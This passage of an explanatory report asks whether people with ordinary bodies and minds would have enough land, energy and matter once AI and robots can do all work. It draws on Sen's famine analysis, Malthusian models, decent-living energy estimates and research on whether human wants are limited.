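# Will there be enough resources for unenhanced humans in a world of advanced technology?

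## What would it mean for resources to be enough?

Economists and philosophers have asked whether people who keep ordinary human bodies and minds will have enough to live on once machines can do all work. The answer depends on how much land, energy and matter exist, how much of them a human life uses, how long they last, and who gets them. Most households today buy food and shelter with wages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that together with robots can do every job a human can do, could raise output enormously while pushing the value of wages towards zero. Machines also use land, energy and materials, so they would compete with people for some of these resources.

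Humans could face competition not only from factory robots but also from superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, and from digital minds, which run on computers and can be either AIs or copies of human brains. Anyone with enough hardware can duplicate a digital mind at will, while the human population grows slowly.

### Who counts as unenhanced

An unenhanced human is a person with an ordinary biological body and mind. Such a person may use medicine to stay healthy but has not merged with machines, uploaded their mind to a computer or had their body or brain redesigned.

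The boundary of this definition is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) reports that in ethics, "enhancement" usually means a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is needed to restore or sustain health. Whether a technology counts as enhancement depends on how it is used, so the same ankle surgery treats an injured cyclist but enhances one who only wants to win.

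Ageing is the hard case, and it matters here because whether slowing it counts as treatment or enhancement determines how many years of food and shelter an unenhanced person may need. Philosophers have tried three ways of drawing the line. The first defines treatment as whatever the medical profession's standards endorse. But doctors have often widened the scope of medicine, and an anti-ageing drug would become treatment once they agreed to prescribe it. The second defines treatment as restoring a function to what is normal for the patient's age and sex. An eighty-year-old with a typical heart for her age is then healthy, and a drug that gave her a younger one would be an enhancement. But vaccines also raise the body's resistance above normal, and hardly anyone objects to them. The third defines treatment as addressing a diagnosable disease, so the question becomes whether ageing is one.

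Biologists disagree about whether ageing is a disease. Gems (2015), in *The aging-disease false dichotomy*, defines ageing as the set of pathologies that increase with advancing age. Natural selection acts only weakly on harm that arrives late in life, so genes that help the young to reproduce can persist even when they later cause disease. On this view, a drug against ageing is ordinary preventive medicine. Feltes (2026), in *Aging is not a disease*, defines disease as functioning far below what is typical for the species at a given age and sex. Ageing happens to nearly everyone, has no clear onset, and has no threshold for diagnosis. Feltes notes that the World Health Organization withdrew a proposal to list "old age" as a diagnosis and substituted "decline in intrinsic capacity". Much of the disagreement is about whom to compare a patient with. A woman of eighty is normal compared with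 her contemporaries but gravely ill compared with a woman of twenty-five. Feltes still favours treatments that delay the decline.

It may be impossible to repair people's health without also enhancing them. Gems (2011) pointed out in *Tragedy and delight* that slowing ageing would postpone cancer, heart disease and dementia together, and would also lengthen life, even if that was not the aim. He cited a tentative projection of an average lifespan of 112 years and a maximum of 140, but he thought stopping ageing altogether was a very remote prospect.

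If medicine stopped someone's ageing, they would still eat ordinary meals, live in an ordinary house and do sums no faster than before, so this report counts them as unenhanced. For estimating resources, how long they live matters more than whether they are called enhanced. Including them makes it harder to provide enough, because their claims on resources have no natural end.

### Three standards of enough

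"Enough" can mean several things, and a world might pass on one meaning and fail on another.

The lowest standard is subsistence, the minimum food, shelter and energy a person needs to stay alive. It is a daily rate, and it is small compared with what people in rich countries now use.

Indefinite survival requires that rate to continue for as long as the person wants to live. A store of food that would last one person a thousand years is plenty for someone with a normal lifespan, but someone who does not age would eventually use it up. That person would need a flow that renews itself, or a stock too large to exhaust on any timescale they care about.

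The human population may also fare differently from the people in it. It can last for millennia while many of them starve, as it did for most of history, or dwindle with nobody starving. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, observe that it would be enough to cause such a decline if a growing number of people decided, given the price of space and education, that they could not afford enough children to replace themselves.

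The highest standard is that people have what they want as well as what they need. Whether any supply could meet this standard depends on whether people's wants have a limit. Some wants, such as having the best view in town, cannot be met for everyone at once.

### What investment can and cannot make more of

Most things people buy, such as houses, tractors, medicines and robots, are reproducible, meaning that someone can make more of them given time and investment. Land, the sunlight that reaches the Earth and, ultimately, matter are non-reproducible. The owner of a scarce non-reproducible resource receives income simply because the resource is scarce, and economists call this income rent. Many ordinary goods combine both kinds of resource. For example, a builder can put up another house, but the supply of land is fixed.

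Human labour has so far been scarce too, because it takes about two decades to raise a worker. Korinek and Stiglitz show in a formal model that if machines could substitute perfectly for workers, investment could increase the supply of labour, and growth would continue until a resource in fixed supply limited it. In the long run, the owners of that resource would receive the gains from further progress. Those gains would be easy to tax because taxing a fixed resource, such as land, does not reduce its supply.

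Technology can change which resources are fixed. Korinek and Stiglitz allow that AI might lift one limit after another, much as economies have so far avoided the limit that fossil fuels seemed to impose. A resource that looks fixed over a decade may not be fixed over a century, so anyone forecasting scarcity has to specify the period.

### Supply and access

There can be enough resources in total without everyone having enough. *Poverty and Famines* (1981), by the economist Amartya Sen, opens by distinguishing starvation, in which some people do not have enough food, from there not being enough food. A food shortage can cause starvation, but so can other things.

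His account of those other things fits in one line of algebra. Write *x* for the list of everything a person owns, including the capacity to work, and *p* for the list of prices, including the wage. The person can obtain any basket of goods that costs no more than *p·x*, the market value of what he or she owns. Write *m* for the cost of the cheapest basket that meets the body's needs. Then, leaving aside charity and theft, the person starves if

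*p·x* < *m*.

The total amount of food affects this condition only indirectly, through prices and what people own. A person can become less able to buy food even as the total rises if their wages fall, their work disappears, or other buyers grow richer and bid up the price of grain.

Bangladesh in 1974 is Sen's clearest case of famine without a fall in the food supply. The Brahmaputra flooded repeatedly from late June to September, and between July and October the price of rice rose by 78 per cent nationally and doubled in some of the worst-hit districts. At one point relief kitchens fed 4.35 million people, more than 6 per cent of the population. The official death toll was 26,000, but one estimate that Sen cites puts excess deaths at around a million by the following January. Yet the country had 15.9 ounces of grain per person per day that year, more than in any other year from 1971 to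 1975. In the three districts that investigators identified as famine districts, the rice harvest grew by 10 to 22 per cent. Some food even left the country during the famine, which Sen finds unsurprising because traders sell to those who can pay, however hungry others are.

Food output per head in 1974 was slightly lower than in the best years of the 1960s, and the government's grain stocks were too low for a larger relief effort, partly because the United States held up food aid over Bangladesh's jute exports to Cuba. More grain for relief would have saved lives. But a national food shortage cannot explain why the famine came in 1974 and not in 1972 or 1973, when the country had less food.

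Ireland in the 1840s is a more famous example of food leaving a starving country, but Bangladesh is a clearer one, because in Ireland supply and access failed together. Blight destroyed about a third of the potato crop of 1845 and nearly all of the next. Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine* estimates that about a million people died. Grain was still exported to England during the famine, and History Ireland's *Food Exports from Ireland 1846-47* describes a continuing argument among historians about the effect. Some treat the exports as a major cause of the deaths, while others doubt that keeping the food in Ireland would have made so much difference.

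Who goes hungry can depend on what each person has to sell. Sen compares a farm labourer on a money wage with a share-cropper, who takes part of the harvest as pay. In a normal year they may be equally poor. If the price of rice doubles, the labourer's wage buys half as much of it, and if a storm has flattened the crop, he may have no wage at all. The share-cropper's part of the harvest is smaller too, but he can eat it. A similar gap could open between people who own a share in what machines produce and people who own only their capacity to work. Sen did not think that a country's general wealth protected the second group. He expected that the high unemployment in Britain and America when he wrote would have caused widespread starvation in both countries without social security.

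### The Malthusian economy and the way out of it

For most of history, the main constraint was supply. In a Malthusian economy, population grows until the typical person lives at subsistence. The term comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, whose *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) argued that unchecked population grows geometrically while food grows only arithmetically. If population doubles five times, and the harvest grows by the size of the original crop with each doubling, population reaches 32 times its original size while the harvest reaches only six times.

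The modern version, as Ó Gráda (2018), in *The Next World and the New World*, sets it out, consists of two relationships. Income depends on population, and population growth depends on income. In symbols, with *y* for income per head and *N* for population:

*y* = *f*(*N*), which falls as *N* rises, because more people share the same land;

growth of *N* = *g*(*y*), which rises with *y*, because people who eat better have more surviving children.

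At some income *y*\*, births equal deaths and the population is stable. If someone invents a better plough, each acre yields more and income rises above *y*\*. More children then survive, the population grows, plots shrink, and income falls back to *y*\*. The lasting effect is a larger population with the same standard of living as before. Giving everyone more food doesn't raise living standards for long either, which is one reason Malthus distrusted poor relief. Only a change in birth or death rates at a given income moves *y*\* itself. Later marriage raises it by reducing births, a restraint Malthus called the preventive check.

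The model fit medieval and early modern Europe fairly well. Ó Gráda reports that population pressure was the most common underlying cause of famine, with bad weather as the trigger, and that high grain prices raised the death rate. However, war contributed to about one in three famines between 1250 and 1800. The link between population and famine also broke before 1800, the date usually given. It broke in England after about 1630, when sustained growth in income per person also began, and in France and Italy from the early eighteenth century, before such growth had started there.

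Even Ireland, the standard illustration, fits only partly. Ó Gráda and a co-author compared 2,387 Irish parishes and found that the more crowded ones were poorer, but the effect was modest. They calculate that if the population had stayed at about 5 million, its level around 1800, instead of reaching 8.2 million in 1841, 34.8 per cent of people would have lived in the worst class of housing instead of 36 per cent.

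Korinek and Stiglitz give the usual two-part explanation of the escape. From the Industrial Revolution onwards, investment and inventions that made workers more productive raised output faster than population growth could absorb it. People in industrial countries also chose to have fewer children, so the larger population used up only part of the gain. In terms of the two equations, *f* kept shifting upwards and *g* stopped rising with income.

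Neither half of the escape is a law of nature. The first depended on inventions that made human work more valuable, but machines that replace workers may make it less valuable. The second depended on parents' choices about family size. Owners who copy software for profit face no such choice, and even among humans, groups that kept having large families would eventually make up more of the population. Korinek and Stiglitz call the escape lucky and say that nothing guarantees it will last.

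### How the question took its present form

Malthus feared that there would be too many people to feed. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes worried about the opposite problem, what people would do with their leisure once technology had met their needs. Writers on AI brought the two concerns together when they began to consider machines that could both produce everything and multiply.

*Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary, sets out an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that cheap substitutes for human workers would pull wages down to the cost of running the substitute, perhaps below what keeps a human alive. People who owned capital would become very rich, and those who owned none would depend on charity or redistribution. If every new mind could also draw on a common pool of resources, the number of minds would probably grow until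 the resources ran short.

Three years later, Korinek and Stiglitz put this in economic terms. They described a "Malthusian race" between "unenhanced humans" and AI for land and energy, which they expect humans to lose in the long run unless people act to prevent it. In an article from the Darden School of Business, Korinek summarized the competing needs in one sentence: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity."

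The sections below first cover what one human life uses, whether wants have a limit, the supply of resources on Earth and in space, and the number of claimants on that supply. They then cover wages, prices, savings and public payments, followed by how advanced AI might divide resources, and end with an assessment of the evidence.

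## How much does one human life use?

An adult body runs on about 100 watts, roughly the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. Someone who eats 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories a day takes in 8.4 to 9 million joules. Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is 97 to 104 joules per second, or watts. Eight billion people therefore need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive. The online essay about superintelligence *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* uses the same two numbers.

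An unenhanced body cannot use much less energy than this. Most of the energy keeps the organs working and holds body temperature near 37°C, so a person who lies in bed all day still uses most of the usual amount. Small people need less than large ones, but nobody can live on a tenth of that amount. Engineers might one day redesign people to be tiny, cooler, or able to hibernate, but those people would be enhanced.

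A digital mind has no such fixed power requirement. Its operator can run it at half speed, pause it for a century or move it to a more efficient chip. Nobody knows how much power a digital mind equal to a human would need, and the first ones might well use more than 100 watts. But engineers could keep lowering that number, which they can't do for an unenhanced body.

### Growing the food

Food energy begins as sunlight, and plants lose nearly all of it. Each square metre of land receives roughly 180 watts of sunlight, averaged over day, night and the seasons. Leaves can use only about half of the spectrum, and they lose more energy in turning light into sugar. The plant then burns some of the sugar and puts some into roots and straw. The field may also have no crop for part of the year.

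A wheat field yielding 3.5 tonnes per hectare, close to the world average, produces about 0.16 watts of grain per square metre. That is less than a thousandth of the sunlight that falls on it. At this rate, growing 100 watts of food takes about 640 square metres, or two and a half tennis courts.

Real diets take more land, because animals turn only a small part of their feed into meat and milk. *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much land it would take to give everyone a basic but decent life with the diets and technology of 2015. The total is 22 million square kilometres, or about 3,000 square metres per person. The need per person ranges from 1,430 square metres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to 7,970 in Iceland. Food is the main use, and meat alone takes 4 million square kilometres.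 About 540 kilowatts of sunlight fall on 3,000 square metres, which is far more than the 100 watts a human body uses, even allowing for the other things the land provides.

Technology could reduce the area needed to feed one person. Some microbes live on hydrogen, which electricity can split from water, and companies already make edible protein from them. If solar panels turned 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity and microbes turned 20 per cent of that electricity into food, 4 per cent of the sunlight would become food. That is more than forty times the share in the wheat field, and 14 square metres of panels could feed one person.

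Making food without farmland takes a lot of power, so it makes sense where land is scarce and power is cheap. At 20 per cent efficiency, a 100-watt diet takes 500 watts of electricity, about as much as the most frugal estimates below for everything else in a modern life. Even a perfectly efficient process would need 100 watts. Crops under lamps would need more than 500 watts, perhaps several kilowatts per person, because plants lose most of the energy in lamplight, as they do in sunlight.

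### A decent living

*Decent Living Standards* (Rao and Min, 2017) lists the goods and services that people need to live decently, not just to survive. Each item must meet at least one basic need without stopping other people from meeting theirs, and must be either the only way to meet that need or the way that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer.

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) turns this list into quantities and estimates how little energy could provide it to everyone in 2050. Each person gets 50 litres of water a day, 20 of them hot, and 15 square metres of floor space in a four-person home kept at around 20°C all year. Each year, everyone gets 4 kilograms of new clothes and travels 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres, depending on how close together people live in their country. Each household has one cooker, one fridge-freezer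 and one laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. Hospitals serve everyone, and children go to school until they are nineteen.

The calculation multiplies the amount of each item by the energy needed to make and run it. For example, 4 kilograms of clothes at 100 megajoules per kilogram comes to 400 megajoules a year, or about 13 watts. All the items together use 15.3 gigajoules a year, or 485 watts. Food and travel use about 95 watts each, while housing, health care and hygiene use about 50 each. The food figure includes farming, delivery, cooking and refrigeration but not the energy in the food itself, so the body's 100 watts are additional.

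The nearly 10 billion people of 2050 would need a total of 149 exajoules of energy a year, more than 60 per cent below world use when the researchers wrote. *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2024) similarly estimates that 8.5 billion people could live decently on 30 per cent of world energy use with the most efficient technology available, or 44 per cent with good technology that is already widespread. Material use would be 3.3 to 4.7 tonnes per person a year, or 29 to 42 per cent of the present world total. The paper's energy figures come from an update of the 2020 model, so the two results are not independent.

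*Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios* (Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer, somewhat higher estimate of 22.3 gigajoules per person a year, or about 700 watts. The study used a different model and assumed today's buildings and transport. More than half of the energy goes to transport. At this rate, eight billion people would use a little over two-fifths of the energy the world used in 2019.

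Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards*, reviewed 96 studies that use this approach. They conclude that decent living for everyone would take less energy than people already consume above that standard, and that estimates for transport vary the most. Several of the reviewers also produced the estimates described here, so the review comes from within the field.

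### Is the basket too small?

McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, used a different method to estimate the energy needed for a similar basket. They started with what people and government in the United Kingdom spent in 2012, cut that spending down to match Rao and Min's list, and traced the energy through the supply chains that actually serve Britain. They arrived at 89 gigajoules a year, or 2.8 kilowatts, nearly six times the 2020 estimate.

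McElroy and O'Neill also doubt that such a life would be decent. By their reading, the list includes no beds, furniture or cutlery, no police, fire service or parliament, and nothing for replacing worn-out buildings and machines. Health spending falls to 18 per cent of the British level. They therefore estimated the energy needed for a second basket, which starts from what British focus groups considered the minimum acceptable and adds universities, government and upkeep. It would take 165 gigajoules a year, or 5.2 kilowatts, and a 53-hour working week. AGI would remove the need for the work but not for the energy.

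Some of the gap exists because the smaller budgets leave things out. Researchers who build a budget item by item tend to forget some items, while those who start from a whole economy include its waste as well as its necessities. Millward-Hopkins, Fisch-Romito and colleagues (2025), in *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland*, added furniture, cleaning products, public buildings, administration and research. They think the earlier global models were perhaps 20 per cent too low.

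An error of that size cannot explain a sixfold difference. Technology probably explains more of it, because McElroy and O'Neill kept the supply chains of 2012, while the 2020 model replaced every building in the world with a highly efficient one. In the Swiss study, the same decent life takes 37 gigajoules (1.2 kilowatts) with 2020 technology and 19.5 gigajoules (about 620 watts) with the technology in a Swiss government plan for 2050. The 2020 model's total also depends on its assumptions, and rises to about 40 gigajoules (1.3 kilowatts) with more generous consumption and less advanced machines.

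The global totals for decent living also assume that nobody takes more than the minimum. In an unequal society, average use has to be well above the minimum for the poorest person to reach it. Hickel and Sullivan add 40 per cent to allow for the level of inequality the public considers fair, and *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* allows for a possible doubling.

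### What better technology could save

Housing and transport offer the most obvious savings. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate that a person in Switzerland needs about 15 per cent less energy in total for a decent life if their home has a heat pump instead of a gas boiler. An electric car makes a similar difference for someone in the countryside. Across the scenarios Kikstra and colleagues examined, better buildings, vehicles and appliances cut the global energy requirement by 30 to 46 per cent by 2040. None of these scenarios includes superintelligence, so very advanced engineering might save more.

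Unlike energy, materials can be reused. *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk, 2023) estimates that one decent life requires about 43 tonnes of material in use at any time. Of this, 32 tonnes serve the person directly, nearly all of it in buildings, and 11 tonnes are in the industries that supply the person. Maintaining and running all this, and feeding the person, takes about 6 tonnes of material a year, with a range of 3 to 14.

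Recycling could supply much of the material used each year, since materials such as steel can be recovered when a building is demolished. Coal is harder to recover once burnt, but clean power could replace it. In the global estimate by Vélez-Henao and colleagues, electricity accounts for a third of the materials used, and switching to clean power would cut the total by 29 per cent. Recycling and growing food without farmland both take energy, so a society with plenty of power could manage with less mining and less land.

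### Living as people do in rich countries

An average person in a rich country uses about 10 kilowatts, a hundred times the power the body itself uses. The exact figure depends on what is counted. Primary energy is the energy in fuel before power stations and engines lose part of it as heat, while final energy is what reaches the user. A footprint also includes the energy other countries use to make a person's imports.

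Hickel and Sullivan put the average footprint in advanced economies at 154 gigajoules of final energy per person a year, or 4.9 kilowatts. McElroy and O'Neill give 8.1 kilowatts for the United Kingdom in 2012, and their comparison with the United States implies about 15 kilowatts there. Ten kilowatts is a round number between the British and American figures and is on the high side for rich countries as a group.

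Much of this energy seems to do little for health or education. *Universal Energy Abundance* (Shastry and Elkind, 2026) compares countries' energy use with their scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Above about 120 gigajoules of primary energy per person per year, or 3.8 kilowatts, the link between energy use and score becomes much weaker. The world average is 2.3 kilowatts per person.

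But they also point out that no country has achieved high economic output with low energy use. Nobody has yet run a whole modern society on 500 watts a person. That figure is an engineering calculation, while the 10-kilowatt figure describes how people actually live.

The table below shows the three levels. The last two rows leave out the energy in food, which would add 100 watts to each. For comparison, the world's final energy use in 2019 averaged about 13 terawatts (a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts).

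| Level | Per person | For 10 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Bare survival (food energy only) | 100 watts | 1 terawatt |
| Decent living (from the most efficient technology to today's systems) | 500–700 watts | 5–7 terawatts |
| Rich-country living (estimates run from 5 to 15 kilowatts) | about 10 kilowatts | about 100 terawatts |

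## Do human wants have a limit?

People in rich countries use about 10 kilowatts each, and most of them would still like more money. If people want more at every income, no supply of land or energy could give everyone what they want. If their wants stop growing at some income, it should be possible to estimate how much would be enough.

### Two views of wants

Economics students usually learn that wants never run out. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the psychologist Paul Bain quotes a textbook co-written by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, which explains scarcity as the result of unlimited wants and limited resources. Economic theory has a more exact version called non-satiation, which says that a person choosing between two baskets of goods always prefers the one with more of something and no less of anything else. Economists use it in some of their main proofs about markets.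 Pettini (2014), in *Beyond Non-Satiation*, traces the assumption to early theorists who thought that people could satisfy any single need, but that a new one would always replace it.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) distinguished absolute needs, such as the need for food, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them puts them above others. He thought relative needs might have no limit, since a rise in the general standard of living also raises what it takes to stand out. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, and then turn their energy to things other than getting richer. He thought that without major wars or a large rise in population, humanity could solve its economic problem, or at least be close to solving it, within a hundred years.

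Pettini reports that most economists who have revisited Keynes's essay think he was wrong. They treat needs and desires as the same thing, and they think desires have no limit.

Part of this dispute disappears once it is clear how quickly extra goods lose their value. The economist Philip Trammell uses a simple formula for satisfaction with a ceiling in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. With *c* for the quantity of goods a person has and *u* for their satisfaction:

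*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*c*)).

Satisfaction never quite reaches 10, so this person always prefers more, which fits the textbook assumption. But at *c* = 5 they already have 99.3 per cent of the satisfaction they could ever get, and doubling their goods adds less than 1 per cent, so they are content for practical purposes, as Keynes expected. If instead *u* = ln *c*, every doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the person is never content.

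### How much money would people choose?

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose how much money they would want in it. People might have named a low figure because they pictured the long hours, risks or crimes it takes to get rich, so the researchers had them choose between imaginary lotteries instead (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The eight prizes increased tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Every lottery had the same odds, so anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen the $100 billion prize.

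Most people didn't choose the largest prize. In 86 per cent of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less. Choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million and then fell, but many people still chose the largest prize. *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds 2022) puts their share at 8 per cent in China, 32 per cent in the United States and 39 per cent in Indonesia. They tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were no more common in rich countries than in poor ones.

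Even the limited answers are large sums. Spending $10 million over fifty years comes to $200,000 a year, while the world now produces about $14,000 in goods and services per person. Giving everyone that much would take roughly fifteen times present output. *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (University of Exeter, 2022) makes the sums look more modest by saying that the richest person's fortune, then over $200 billion, could pay for more than two hundred thousand ideal lives, but this is true only if each life costs $1 million.

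Choosing an imaginary prize is a weak measure of what people want. Nobody had to live with their choice, and some may have named a modest sum because it seemed more decent. Others may have turned down $100 billion because they feared the attention, not because they would have run out of things to buy. They also had today's products in mind and couldn't ask for ones that don't exist yet, just as nobody in 1900 could have asked for antibiotics.

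A deeper problem is that each person imagined winning alone. Today, $10 million buys a house on the coast partly because most other people can't afford one. If everyone had $10 million, it would buy much less of anything in fixed supply. But people who chose $100 billion weren't necessarily greedy. They were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, although most still planned to spend it on themselves.

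Some economists replied that better evidence already existed. Richard Easterlin had used an American survey from 1975 to 1991 in which people said which of ten goods, including a second car and a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people's wants rose as fast as their incomes, so they remained about two goods short on average. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 people in the survey. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and richer people had fewer than poorer ones. The survey can't show whether people wanted goods that weren't on the list, but this weakens Easterlin's conclusion as much as theirs. Bain also reports that only about half of the survey's respondents wanted a lot of money. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the desire for wealth seems to depend partly on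 the society people live in.

### Does happiness stop rising with income?

If people run out of useful things to buy, the very rich should be no happier than the comfortable. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) found this pattern in more than 450,000 responses to a daily American survey, which asked whether people had felt emotions such as happiness, worry and sadness for much of the previous day. Happiness rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, although people's overall judgement of their lives kept improving as income rose.

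In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) found that average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. The 33,391 participants, all employed American adults, reported how they felt at random moments through a phone app, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Killingsworth suspects that earlier studies missed the rise at higher incomes because they asked yes-or-no questions. More than 80 per cent of better-off people's answers to such questions were already the most positive possible, which left little room to record any improvement.

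The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness levelled off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. They suggest that money does little to relieve the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

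This did not settle the matter. The joint team had taken its threshold from the 2010 study. *Income and emotional well-being* (Bennedsen, 2024) instead estimated the threshold from the joint team's data, and found that happiness stopped rising at around $200,000 for happy and unhappy people alike. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) fitted a flexible curve and found no clear levelling off before $200,000, with too few people above that income to be sure what happens there. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) used much larger surveys of life satisfaction. It found a limit at about £40,000 in Britain and €50,000 in Germany, after adjusting for household size, but none in the United States.

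In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth studied people far richer than those in his first sample and found that these wealthy people were happier than those earning over $500,000 a year. Their life satisfaction was close to 6 on a 7-point scale, compared with just above 4 for people on low incomes, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication.

All of these studies compare richer people with poorer people, so they can't show what would happen if someone's income changed. Rohrer and Wenz make this objection to the joint paper in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions* (2024). Lotteries give better evidence because chance picks the winners. In *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found that winning $100,000 raised life satisfaction by a very small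 amount, 0.037 standard deviations, and that the effect did not fade over the years. They detected no effect on happiness.

Nobody has found a firm income at which happiness stops rising, but the gains from extra money are small. In the phone data, median happiness differs by only about five points out of 100 between people with household incomes of $15,000 and those with $250,000. On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain in happiness takes another doubling of income. If the 2021 correlation were causal, making everyone fifteen times richer would raise average happiness by about 0.3 standard deviations.

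Even that could be too high, because part of the benefit may come from being richer than other people. Easterlin noticed that Americans' average life satisfaction didn't clearly rise even as the country grew much richer. *Economic development and emotional well-being* gives comparison with others as one explanation. But money may also help in ways that don't depend on rank. Killingsworth found in 2021 that people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74 per cent of the link between income and happiness. Abundance couldn't make everyone richer than average, but it could give everyone more control and fewer worries about bills.

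### Rank and unique things

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term positional goods for things whose value depends on how one person's share compares with everyone else's. Only one person in ten can be in the top tenth, however rich the society becomes. Similarly, a person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but the advantage disappears if everyone does it.

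Competing for rank can use resources, even though rank itself uses none. Chess players compete for titles with only a board and pieces, while people competing to build the tallest tower use a lot of steel. Trammell expects the rich to compete increasingly by owning productive assets, and in the purest case by trying to top the wealth rankings. Two people in such a contest could keep claiming land and energy without getting any more enjoyment from them.

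People can avoid some of this waste by competing at different things. A town with a choir, a football league and a vegetable show has more winners than one where people compete only over money. But this doesn't help a person who wants to be richer than everyone else.

Other things are scarce because they are unique. Trammell's examples include natural beaches and historical artefacts. A factory can copy a painting perfectly, but the copy isn't the one the artist touched. An evening with a particular human musician is scarce in the same way. Enjoying these things need not use up many resources, so the difficulty is mainly in deciding who gets access.

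Taking turns helps only when few people want a turn. A beach with room for 1,000 visitors a day can admit 365,000 a year. If all eight billion people wanted to go, each would get one day about every 22,000 years.

Most people accept substitutes. Trammell notes that the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because companies kept inventing other drinks. Similarly, engineers could build new beaches that most swimmers would like just as well, though someone who wants the beach where they played as a child would still have to share it.

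### Contests

In lawsuits, wars, advertising and computer security, the outcome depends on how much each side spends compared with the other. If two rivals each spend 1,000 instead of 10, each still accounts for half of the total, but together they have used a hundred times as much. Such contests can therefore use up resources without making anyone better off.

In some contests, people eventually have little reason to spend more. Trammell gives the example of a court case in which both sides already have excellent lawyers. The verdict then depends on the strength of the evidence, and another lawyer adds almost nothing. War may be different. When armies are small, the weaker side sometimes wins by luck, but when they are very large, the bigger one may be almost certain to win. An extra weapon then stays as valuable as ever, so neither side can safely stop building more.

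Rivals in an arms race could agree to stop, since both would be as secure as before and have more left for other things. But each would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement. If they can't check, the race could consume a surplus of any size, even if every citizen on both sides had modest wants.

### Wants that fade slowly

People tire of most goods quickly. Someone with a warehouse full of cars and clothes would gain little from a second one. Trammell points to a few wants that may fade much more slowly, if at all.

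The desire for more years of life may have no limit, since a healthy person may value the next year as much as the last one. But a person who lives longer still uses about as much food and energy each year.

Philanthropists can want far more. If donors only want to end poverty and disease, they will eventually run out of people to help. But some people are total utilitarians, who think the best world is the one with the most total happiness. If it became possible to build happy digital minds, a total utilitarian might value the trillionth as much as the first. Trammell shows that one such person, with enough capital, could in principle direct nearly the whole economy towards building such minds.

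Inventions also create new wants. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have expected everyone to tire eventually of horses, cheese and yurts. They would have been right about those goods, but no number of horses can do what a car or a smartphone does. Each invention raises the formula's ceiling on satisfaction, so people can tire of every particular good and still keep wanting new ones. But new goods don't have to use more resources than old ones. A smartphone replaces a camera, a map and a shelf of records, and uses far less material than they do.

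Ordinary bodies also limit how much people can enjoy, since people are awake for only about sixteen hours a day. Trammell notes that time, appetite, stamina and space at home are all scarce, so using one good often means giving up another. He suggests that people might change their brains to feel more well-being in each hour, but they would then no longer be unenhanced.

A day has only 24 hours, but a person can use a great deal of energy in that time. A private jet in flight burns fuel at roughly 10 megawatts, about a thousand times what an average person in a rich country uses for everything. If everyone wanted to spend their days flying in private jets, even a very rich world would struggle to provide it.

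### What would people want once machines did the work?

Keynes worried about how people would fill their leisure. He suggested a fifteen-hour week because he thought most people would need some work to be content.

Nick Bostrom takes this worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. Machines would take over much more than paid jobs. If a pill kept people fit, they would no longer need to exercise for their health, and if a machine could choose their furniture better than they could, they would have much less reason to shop for it. People might still want to be useful, and abundance would make that harder.

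Bostrom thinks many things would still be worth wanting, including pleasure, rich experiences and activities people do for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as climbers do when they refuse a helicopter ride to the summit. Other goals would come from traditions and relationships. For example, a friend may want a particular person to speak at their wedding, even if a machine would speak better. Few of these things take much land or energy.

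Bostrom also suggests that very rich people might keep striving for money because they want ever more expensive treatments to prolong life, have large projects to pay for, or want more than their neighbours.

### Which wants could everyone satisfy?

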